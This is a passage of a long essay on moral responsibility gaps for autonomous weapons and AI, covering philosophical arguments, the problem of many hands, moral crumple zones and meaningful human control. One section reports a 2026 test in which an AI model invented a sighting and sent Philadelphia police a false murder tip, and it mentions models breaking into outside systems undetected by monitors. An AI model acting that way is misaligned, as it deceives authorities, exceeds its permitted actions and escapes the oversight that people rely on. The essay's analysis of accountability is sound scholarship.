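Matthias anticipated this point in a footnote. He wrote that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best possible performance, that is no guarantee against error and therefore "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". But we don't usually demand a guarantee before we hold people responsible. A surgeon can't predict which patients will die during surgery but is still to blame for operating without good reason. A careful person uses statistics to decide whether a risk is worth taking.

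A better defence of Matthias is that whether people should have foreseen an error depends on how the error is described. If the description is as broad as "the program will sometimes be wrong", everyone foresees every error and ignorance never excuses anyone, but if it is as narrow as "the program will mistake this load of pipes for rockets", nobody foresees anything and everyone has an excuse. A sensible description would have shown people which precaution to take. In the truck case, that might be "the program was trained on few farm vehicles and may misread them", which points to a trial on farmland.

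Some errors may not be foreseeable even in this sense. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that a gap may remain if nobody could or should have foreseen the consequences. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen in war, in which a system flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons that no user could have predicted. If someone has to review the video, they see that there is no weapon, and nobody gets hurt. If the system controls an autonomous weapon, the mistake leads to an attack. Users may not know which limits to place on the weapon, because they don't know what kinds of mistake the system makes.

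The users can still be responsible, though. Wood and Rebera also note that using an opaque system can be negligent if people can foresee that its unpredictability will lead to danger. If an army is aware that it doesn't know how a weapon fails, it has a reason to keep the weapon away from civilians. Parnas made a similar argument about missile defence.

Blaming commanders for the risks they take has the awkward consequence that a lucky commander deserves as much blame as an unlucky one. A second commander in the next valley might use the same program with the same ten-second limit and kill nobody, because nobody there happens to be moving pipes. The families may also feel that blaming the first commander for a bad time limit falls short of blaming someone for five deaths. But this view allows people to criticise the second commander while criticism can still do some good.

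### Machines compared with soldiers

Commanders have always sent out subordinates whose actions they could not fully predict. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, used this fact against Sparrow, arguing that armies already distribute responsibility through the chain of command and can do the same for autonomous weapons.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, attacked the comparison with child soldiers. They agreed that children can do serious wrong for which nobody is fully responsible, for example when a ten-year-old kills someone and the parents had no reason to expect it. But they thought responsibility was clear in the case of the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in central Africa. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings because they gave weapons to children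 and led them into situations where unjust killing was likely. Similarly, someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is negligent, and relying on the learner's partial competence is no excuse.

Sparrow's supporters can point out that when an adult soldier commits a crime against orders, the soldier bears much of the blame and the commander often bears less. If a machine takes the soldier's place, nobody bears the soldier's share. Simpson and Müller's examples suggest that some of it passes to the commander, since it is worse to rely on a subordinate that can't tell right from wrong than on one that can. But probably not all of it does, because a commander who took every reasonable precaution is no guiltier when the subordinate is a machine.

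*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) challenges the comparison from the other side. It argues that decisions by frightened, tired people in battle have always been opaque, and that AI systems can make responsibility clearer by recording what information they used and which options they rejected. On this view, the real ethical problem is that machines may be too unpredictable. Records would help an inquiry into the truck strike. They could show how long the operator looked and what time limit the commander had set, but they would not explain why the program mistook pipes for rockets.

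### Blaming the machine after all

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that machines create any special gap in responsibility. He argues that we can hold AI to account much as we do people, by imposing sanctions, correcting its bad habits and making sure it improves. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* similarly challenges Sparrow's assumption that punishing a robot is pointless.

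Correction is worthwhile, since retraining the truck program on pictures of farm vehicles might save lives. But it is more like repairing a faulty brake than blaming a driver, and it faces the same difficulty as Floridi and Sanders's proposal to sanction programs by deleting them.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* leaves open whether machines could one day be morally responsible. It describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces someone's nerve cells one at a time with microchips that do the same work, and questions whether it would still be absurd to think that a machine might feel pain. But feeling pain would not be enough to make a machine morally responsible, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

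The chapter also warns against confusing a lack of responsible people with a failure to identify them. If you step in chewing gum on the pavement, someone is to blame, even if you never find out who. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, several people had made mistakes, and it was hard to work out how much blame each deserved. Many supposed responsibility gaps may be cases of this kind, known as the problem of many hands.

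### Whether a gap would matter if fewer people died

Simpson and Müller accept that military robots would sometimes kill civilians without anyone being to blame, but they deny that this makes it wrong to use the robots. They start from ordinary engineering, where a bridge must be safe under specified conditions, such as carrying vehicles of up to 5 tons for 100 years. If it falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and if someone drives a 7-ton truck onto it, the driver is. But if it falls in a flood expected only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere.

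They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. For some products, one failure doesn't show whether the product meets it. If an anti-malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000, only data on many patients can show whether it stays within that limit. The company may owe a patient who hallucinates compensation even though it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

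By the same reasoning, society might tolerate a robot that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants. The obvious objection is that patients agree to take a drug and expect to benefit from it, while civilians in a war zone have agreed to nothing. Simpson and Müller answer by comparing policies, two of which they take from the philosopher James Lenman. Each policy applies to 20 million people who would otherwise face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death.

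| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but seems unfair, because it makes 1 million people five times less safe than before for the benefit of the rest. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller argue that robots could be like G. One side's soldiers would no longer face any risk, and the other side's civilians would face less than they did from human soldiers. They require the civilians' risk to be lower than with an all-human army and as low as the technology allows.

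A lower error rate does not guarantee that a system meets these demanding conditions, because the total risk to civilians also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes a week and wrongly kills a civilian in 4% of them. A new system halves the error rate but allows 300 strikes a week. The expected number of civilians killed each week rises from four to six. The system would then meet the army's standard of accuracy but fail Simpson and Müller's first condition. For the same reason, a lower error rate for Maven would not by itself show that civilians in Iran were safer.

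Sparrow would object that saving lives does not excuse an army from answering for the people it kills. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that we blame people mainly to prevent further wrongs and to affirm the worth of the victim, and that there are other ways to do both. For example, an engineer can repair the program so that it doesn't repeat the error, and a funeral can honour the dead.

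Neither substitute seems adequate for the truck case. Engineers will repair a program only if someone makes them look for the fault, and the threat of blame is one reason to look. A funeral shows that the dead mattered to those who mourn them, but Sparrow thinks those who did the killing owe the relatives an answer. Since people can owe an answer without being to blame, the ethics of war may require accountability for every death but not a guilty person for each one.

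Sparrow later became more cautious about the theory. His *Robots and Respect* (2016) concludes that the case for regarding autonomous weapons as evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to justify a ban.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has run several problems together. They distinguish four, which the truck case can illustrate:

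| Gap | What is missing | In the truck case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed for a wrong | Everyone involved has a reasonable excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own reasons and actions to one another | The operator can't say why the program marked the truck |
| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | The ministry relies on a private supplier whose work outsiders can't examine |
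| Active responsibility | Awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm | The programmer never thinks about farms, because choosing where to fly is the army's job |

Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with culpability, but an army could close that gap and still have the other three. Even if a court convicted the commander, the operator would still be unable to explain the mark. The gaps can also arise without a learning system, as the outdated database entry behind the Minab school strike suggests.

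Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise three common responses to these problems. They call Matthias and Sparrow fatalists for treating the gap as impossible to close, and Simpson and Müller deflationists for underestimating how much AI changes. The third group, the solutionists, expect one technical or legal remedy, such as software that explains its outputs or stricter liability for manufacturers, to close every gap. Explanations would help the operator with moral accountability, for example, but would not make a programmer care about farms.

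Calling Simpson and Müller deflationists is not entirely fair, since they think public authorities have a duty to regulate these weapons and are to blame for deaths that result if they fail to. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are right that when people can regularly avoid blame, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

### The wish to punish someone

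Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls Sparrow's dilemma the classic statement of the responsibility gap. A year earlier he had described a related problem, the retribution gap. When someone suffers a serious wrong, people want to see the wrongdoer punished. If a robot did the harm and nobody deserves punishment for it, people still want punishment but have no proper target for it, and they may choose a scapegoat.

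A responsibility gap concerns who deserves blame, while a retribution gap concerns what people feel when nobody seems to deserve enough of it. Evidence from partly automated cars suggests that people often direct this feeling at the nearest person. TU Delft's AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control, published in *AI and Ethics*, describes an experiment in which participants mainly blamed the driver for crashes, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid them. The truck's operator is in a similar position, although the participants were not judging soldiers. Because the operator pressed the button, the public may direct its anger at the operator rather than at the commander who set the time limit.

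Some philosophers think much of the dispute comes from disagreement about what the philosopher Peter Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that the debate about machines repeats an older one about these attitudes. If being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, a death that leaves the relatives with nobody to resent seems to be a moral problem in itself. But if blame is mainly a tool for preventing harm, such a death is a tragedy that need not leave a responsibility gap, provided that someone fixes the cause. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* examines how victims can make sense of what happened to them when nobody can justifiably be blamed.

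### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are responsibility gaps, cases where harm calls for blame that nobody can fairly bear. They argue that whenever an autonomous machine does harm, either it was an accident and nobody deserves blame, or someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator is indirectly to blame. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to avoid a crash but is still to blame for getting drunk.

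In a later paper, *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) reject the claim that there are responsibility gaps, which they define as cases where an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, even though no human being can be blamed for it. They argue that people see such gaps because they overlook indirect blame or refuse to accept that some harms are accidents. This is a strong reply to Matthias, whose own example of the technician and the Mars vehicle shows that people already accept blameless losses. It is weaker against Sparrow, who could agree that nobody is to blame and still object to a weapon that routinely kills people in this way.

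Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think such a weapon is dangerous for another reason. They say that it has a control gap, meaning that the machine has more power to affect the world than ability to use that power with proper regard for moral reasons. A machine need not understand morality to avoid a control gap, as long as it behaves closely enough to how a morally competent agent would, or people make up for what it lacks. They argue that people have a duty to close control gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable, and they list four methods:

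- making the machine a moral agent, which is not possible at present;
- giving people meaningful control over it;
- engineering it to be safer;
- using social controls.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes a similar change in terms. It argues that the existing concept is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The first term fits cases like the chewing gum, where someone may be responsible but nobody can tell who.

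The main advantage of the new vocabulary is that people can find a control gap before anyone dies. On the day the commander set the ten-second limit, the truck program could already pick out targets among farms it had never been tested on, and the operator had no time to correct it. An inspector could have pointed this out without deciding who would be to blame for a future accident, and a commander who ignored the warning could hardly have claimed afterwards that the machine was unpredictable. The new vocabulary doesn't settle every question the old one raised. People still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and the civilians who bear the risk may not accept an army's answer. Nor does it reduce the need to explain a death afterwards.

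## Errors to which many people and organisations contribute

An inquiry into the truck strike could blame many people, from the programmer who chose the training pictures to the operator who pressed the button. It would struggle to divide the blame among them, because each could truthfully reply that the others might also have prevented the deaths.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article, "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials". He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it.

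In a responsibility gap, everyone involved has a good excuse. In the problem of many hands, most of the excuses are bad or only partly good, but it is hard to find out who did what and how much it mattered. Better records and a longer inquiry can therefore help with the problem of many hands, but they can't close a true gap, where they would only confirm that nobody was at fault.

Thompson rejected two common answers to the question of who is responsible for such errors. Blaming whoever is at the top is simple, but that person may have had no way of knowing about the error, and publicly "taking responsibility" can become a ritual with no consequences for the leader. Blaming the whole organisation treats an official who objected to a policy the same as one who pushed it through. Thompson wanted to judge officials individually, by asking whether each made a difference to the outcome and whether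 each acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Like Weizenbaum, he gave little weight to officials' excuse that someone else would have done the same in their place.

By this method, the time limit gives the truck's operator a partial excuse of compulsion, but the commander has none. The programmer's excuse depends on whether anyone had told the engineers where the army would fly. An inquiry could settle these questions of fact.

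Sharing a task among many people can also make an error more likely. Suppose five people check a target in turn, and each independently catches 80% of the errors that reach them. Then only 0.2⁵, or about 1 error in 3,000, gets past all five. If each relaxes because four others are checking, and catches only 50%, then 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, gets through, which is almost a hundred times as many errors with the same number of checks.

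### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing and added three more reasons why people escape accountability for harm. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

The first barrier to assigning responsibility is the number of people and organisations involved. Teams write software, companies build it into products with parts from other companies, and operators use it in ways that affect the result. After the Minab school strike, for example, the analysts, the people who maintained the targeting database, the headquarters staff and Palantir could each point to someone else who might have caught the outdated entry.

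The second barrier is the belief that bugs are inevitable. Every large program has errors, so people come to treat a particular error like bad weather. On February 25, 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office traced the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by a stored value of 0.1 that was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error was

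100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

The rounding error was a bug, but the deaths were not inevitable. Israeli users had reported the clock drift two weeks earlier. The Army then warned crews against "very long" running times but did not say how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in about a minute. Corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Nissenbaum argues that calling something a bug tends to end the search for the people who could have dealt with it.

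Nissenbaum's third barrier is blaming the computer. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches because face recognition software had matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred image from a shop's security camera. Williams recalled that when he held the image beside his face, one detective remarked to another that the computer must have got it wrong. The match was wrong, but the report on it had included a warning that it was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. People ignored that warning. The police showed Williams's photograph to a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft, and a magistrate signed the warrant.

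The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies assert their rights over a program but use its licence to disclaim responsibility for what it does. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited the company's liability to less than $10 million. American military suppliers may have further protection, because courts grant some contractors immunity.

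Nissenbaum proposed three remedies:

- People should keep accountability separate from the duty to compensate. A fixed sum of money can be split among those who owe it, so that each pays less, but one person's blame does not shrink because someone else is also to blame.
- The profession should agree on a standard of care, including simpler designs, independent audits and good documentation. Then an engineer who falls short of it can't plead that all software has bugs.
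- The law should impose strict liability for defective software, which means that the producer pays for harm even without fault and so has a reason to prevent it.

The first remedy would keep an army from treating a payment to the farm workers' families as settling the matter. The second would help most in the truck case, because an independent auditor would probably have asked what kinds of vehicle were missing from the training pictures. Strict liability would give the supplier an incentive to ask the same question, but it would do little about the commander's time limit and might even reassure a commander that somebody else would pay.

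### Fault when an expert system errs

For many years, computer science students learned about this subject from a short passage in the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The second and third editions (2003 and 2010) list a loss of accountability among the risks of AI and give the example of a doctor who relies on an expert system's wrong diagnosis.

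Russell and Norvig thought people should ask "Who is at fault if the diagnosis is unreasonable?", because a doctor who chooses the treatment with the best expected result is not negligent just because the patient dies. They reported that courts had so far treated diagnostic systems like medical textbooks, leaving doctors responsible for understanding the reasoning and deciding whether to accept it. They added that if the systems became reliably more accurate than doctors, a doctor might be liable for *not* following one.

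The textbook comparison works for a program such as MYCIN, which could show the rules behind its advice, but not for the truck's operator, who saw a score of 0.91 without reasons and had six seconds to decide. The operator's position is worse if we also accept the remark about accurate systems. If people blame operators both for accepting a wrong mark and for rejecting a right one, operators answer for both kinds of error with little means of avoiding either.

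The fourth edition (2020) no longer treats loss of accountability as a separate risk. It lists establishing accountability among the principles that organisations commonly adopt for AI, and adds discussions of lethal autonomous weapons and of trust and transparency, including testing, certification and systems that explain their results. It covers more ways to make a system trustworthy than the earlier editions did, but deals less directly with who is at fault when the system still errs.

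In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", a chapter they circulated in 2011, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that officials already protect themselves with procedures that spread responsibility so widely that nobody can find a person to blame. They suggested that an expert system's impartial verdict could protect officials even better. An override button might not help, because an official who wrongly overrides the machine will be blamed personally, while one who goes along with it can blame the machine.

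A small calculation shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that the machine is wrong about a target, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. Overriding it is right whenever *p* is above 0.5. But suppose the official gets full blame for a mistaken override and only a fraction *a* of that blame for accepting a mistaken verdict. The expected blame is 1 − *p* for overriding and *a* × *p* for accepting, so overriding is safer for the official only when

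*p* > 1 / (1 + *a*).

If *a* is one tenth, the official will not override the machine until they are 91% sure that it is wrong. The numbers are invented, but an army could produce automation bias by the way it assigns blame, even among people who check the output carefully.

### The moral crumple zone

Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected people to use machines to avoid blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the reverse in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

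One of Elish's two main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, and traced those mistakes to poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room. Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, a skill that automation had given them little chance to practise.

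The term can apply even when the operator is at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, that the company had disabled the car's own emergency braking in self-driving mode, and that it supervised its drivers poorly. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and people who had made more consequential choices than Vasquez faced no criminal charge.

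Soldiers can be in a similar position, like the Patriot crews whose batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. This may become more common as one person supervises many machines. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, reviews the literature on drone swarms and warns that the operator nearest the system tends to be blamed unless the organisation has defined who is responsible for what. In his account, organisations turn a legal duty into an on-screen prompt that the operator must confirm. The operator then keeps formal responsibility but may have lost any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. Longo draws on other people's research and does not count cases, so his review does not show how often operators get more blame than they deserve.

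Elish's prediction and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's can both be true because they concern people of different rank. A minister or a general can cite the machine's output and has staff to explain it to the public, whereas a log shows that the operator pressed the button. In the calculation above, blaming operators fully for accepting the machine's errors (*a* = 1) would give them the right incentive to override it. But it would leave the commander with no incentive to allow them more than ten seconds, and the extra time would probably prevent more errors than any amount of courage by the operator.

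### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The incident involved no weapon and nobody was hurt, but enough of the chain of events is public to show who did what. Anthropic was running the model, its own Claude Haiku 4.5, in an automated test. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of these pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site with a form for tips.

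Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a suspect. Hutchinson's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or submitting anything "destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

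| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip, which is later found marked as spam | 0 |
| July 30 | Anthropic reports other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems | 12 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers the tip | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

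Nobody monitoring the test noticed the tip at the time. Anthropic found it in a review of its models' past activity. The review had begun in July, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. The police had the tip in their records but didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. A spam label had kept it from homicide investigators, and officials did not explain why it was labelled that way.

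Anthropic took responsibility for the incident as a company. It notified the agencies involved in this and similar cases, briefed the White House, began changing its training, and switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring worked. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

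Web pages are full of forms, so anyone who tells a model to carry out tasks on random pages can foresee that it will fill some in. There was therefore no responsibility gap here. The people who wrote the instructions listed several harmful actions but left out a common one. They could have forbidden submissions or run the test on copies of web pages. The word "destructive" gave little protection because it left the model to decide whether a false tip counted. The people who trained a model that would make up a sighting also contributed, as did those responsible for the monitoring that missed it. After July 30 the company had a particular reason to search its records quickly, but it took another 60 days to find the tip.

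This case is easier than most cases of many hands because nearly everyone involved worked for one company, so the police knew where to direct their complaint. Outsiders cannot tell how to divide the blame among the people who wrote the instructions, trained the model and monitored it. Thompson would want to know, but the police could demand better safeguards without knowing. The weakness is that the police depended on Anthropic to find and admit the error. Had the company stayed silent, the tip would have remained one more piece of spam. A military supplier whose error stays inside a classified network would be under even less outside pressure to report it.

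### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that the problem can be worse than hard to investigate. They claim to prove that once AI agents become independent enough, no way of dividing responsibility can meet four reasonable conditions, which they call axioms:

1. Attributability: a party gets a share of responsibility for an outcome only if its actions made a difference to how likely the outcome was.
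2. Foreseeability bound: a party's share can't exceed the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome, given what it knew and did.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one party gets a share above some minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem covers groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop, as when a doctor reviews a program's advice and the program adjusts to the doctor's response. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, both expressed as fractions. Let *A* be the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in the loop. They argue that no member of the loop, human or machine, can predict the joint result with a probability above 1 − *A*, because everyone's prediction depends on an agent whose behaviour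 is partly hidden.

The rest is arithmetic. By the second axiom, nobody's share can exceed 1 − *A*. By the first, nobody outside the loop gets a share, because the theorem concerns outcomes that only its members affect. If the loop has *n* members, their shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when

*A* > 1 − 1/*n*.

The third axiom plays no part in the contradiction. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through these examples, each with a loop of three members and so a threshold of about 0.667:

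| Example | *A* | Largest share for one member | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with diagnostic and treatment programs | 0.175 | 0.825 | 2.475 |
| Trading firm | 0.621 | 0.379 | 1.137 |
| The same firm with more independent agents | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 |

In the last case, a tenth of the responsibility falls on nobody. The paper argues that more audits would not help unless the agents were also made less autonomous. The hospital and the original trading firm are below the threshold, so the only example above it is what the paper calls a near-future system. The paper also tests the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but acknowledges that this checks the model's consistency and not whether it fits real organisations.

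The fit is poor, mainly because of the second axiom. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. If the stranger dies, the shooter could have predicted the death with a probability of only one sixth, so the axiom limits the shooter's responsibility to one sixth. Nobody else is involved, so the other five sixths go to no one. The example has no AI and no loop, so Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that responsibility can always be fully divided where there are no loops can't be right for unlikely outcomes. Their argument for it assumes that the contributors' chances of predicting the outcome add up to at least 1. Foresight matters to blame because it gives people reason to take care, and the shooter had ample reason to take care given a one in six chance of killing someone.

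The completeness axiom is also doubtful because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount, like the compensation that Nissenbaum wanted to keep separate from blame. But two people who plan a murder together can each be fully to blame for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the axiom by citing joint and several liability, but that rule allows a court to hold each defendant liable for the whole harm, which gives a total above 1.

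The model also leaves out the people who matter most in many real cases. A commander who decides whether to switch a system on, or a supplier who chose its training data, may be outside the loop but can greatly affect who dies. The truck case has no loop, since the program had stopped learning and did not react to the operator's decisions. On the police website, Claude had no human partner. The theorem applies to neither case, although many people contributed to both.

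Its formula even suggests that responsibility is easier to divide fully among more members. With *A* at 0.7, a loop of three can't divide it fully, but a loop of ten can, because its largest possible total is 3. Inquiries into real accidents usually find that having more people involved makes responsibility harder to divide. Machines can also receive shares. If the three members of the hospital's loop could predict an outcome equally well, the division that Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend would give the doctor a third of the responsibility and the two programs the rest, which would mean little to the patient's family.

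Their practical advice is better than their theorem. They recommend that designers keep AI agents from adapting to human reviewers during a decision. If a targeting program could learn from each approval which kinds of target an operator accepts, it might start proposing targets that the operator would approve whether or not they were correct, and the approvals would no longer be an independent check.

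## Human control over automated decisions to use force

An operator's approval is an independent check only if the operator can tell a good recommendation from a bad one and has time to act on that judgment. If time runs out, the outcome depends on how the army has divided the work between person and machine.

### Approval, veto and task-setting

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
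|---|---|---|
| Approval ("human in the loop") | Authorises each attack | There is no attack |
| Veto ("human on the loop") | Watches, and can stop an attack | The attack goes ahead |
| Task-setting ("human out of the loop") | Chooses the type of target, the area and the hours in advance | The attack goes ahead, perhaps with nobody watching |

Suppose a system marks 60 targets an hour, 6 of them wrongly, and an operator needs two minutes to check each one, so can check only 30. If every attack needs approval, and the operator approves only targets they have checked, the other 30 wait. If attacks go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, the army attacks those 30 without a check, about 3 of them wrongly. Wiener's warning that criticism may come too late applies most directly to a veto.

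Approval loses this advantage when operators approve what they haven't checked. The truck's operator had an approval button, but the commander's time limit made it work much like an unused veto. Some weapons have a switch for changing the arrangement during a battle. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't prescribe any one of the three arrangements.

Wood and Rebera point out that a person who can approve or veto a system's decisions does not necessarily control them. The person may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step, or may be too slow to intervene, as anyone would be when trying to stop a single high-frequency share trade.

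The public cares whether a human makes the decision to use lethal force. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Support fell as automation rose, and the least popular use in every country was lethal force without a human decision. But people who thought AI was generally beneficial also tended to support its military uses, and moral objections to lethal machines mattered mainly for fully autonomous use. A survey like this can't show whether people would still feel reassured by a human approval that takes six seconds.

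### Meaningful human control

The campaigners at Article 36 brought "meaningful human control" into the debate but gave engineers no exact definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one. It starts from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to help a person lying in the street and still be unable to leave the house, because the fear doesn't respond to that reason. The paper treats a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and applies both conditions to it.

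The first condition, tracking, requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The system must get the facts right, and not by luck. For example, it should show children at the target whenever they are there, and only then. It must also change its behaviour when the facts give people a reason to change their plans.

The truck program fails on both counts. It would have marked the truck whether the load was rockets or pipes. Even if the truck had been a launcher, the four farm workers beside it might have been a reason to wait, and the program could not take them into account. A more accurate launcher detector would solve only the first problem.

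Tracking is a matter of degree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must set a threshold for how reliable is enough, but they don't say what it should be.

The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who designs or uses it. That person need not be at the controls, because responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as it does for the drunk driver. Pilots, for example, usually defer to an airliner's collision-avoidance system because they have only a split second to react. They must therefore check beforehand, or have someone check for them, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. If an inspector does this check badly, responsibility may trace back to the inspector.

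Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, divides tracing into two requirements: someone must understand what the system can do, and the same person must recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. In the truck case, the programmer came closest to meeting the first and the commander the second, but nobody met both. By this definition, the army had lost control of the program before the operator started work.

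Under this definition, even a weapon with no operator could be under meaningful human control if it responded well enough to the reasons of its designers or of legislators. Control also doesn't make a weapon's use right, because the people in charge may have bad reasons, and an army that wants to destroy a village can have excellent control over the weapons it uses.

Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons don't always favour one action. Suppose a real launcher is parked near two farm workers. Attacking now may kill them, while waiting may let the crew fire on a town. Reasonable officers could disagree even if they had all the facts. If the software displays only one recommendation, an operator who accepts it may never learn that there was a choice to make. The software could display both options with the reasons for each, but these would take longer than ten seconds to read.

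### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to build the relevant reasons into the weapon. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* and several technical papers, he described an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out:

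1. The governor compares the proposed attack with stored rules drawn from the laws of war and from the orders for the mission.
2. If any rule forbids the attack, the weapon holds fire. It also holds fire if no order calls for the attack, so that the default is not to shoot.
3. If the attack passes, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and an aiming point that would reduce it.
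4. If the expected harm is still out of proportion to the military value of the target, the weapon holds fire.

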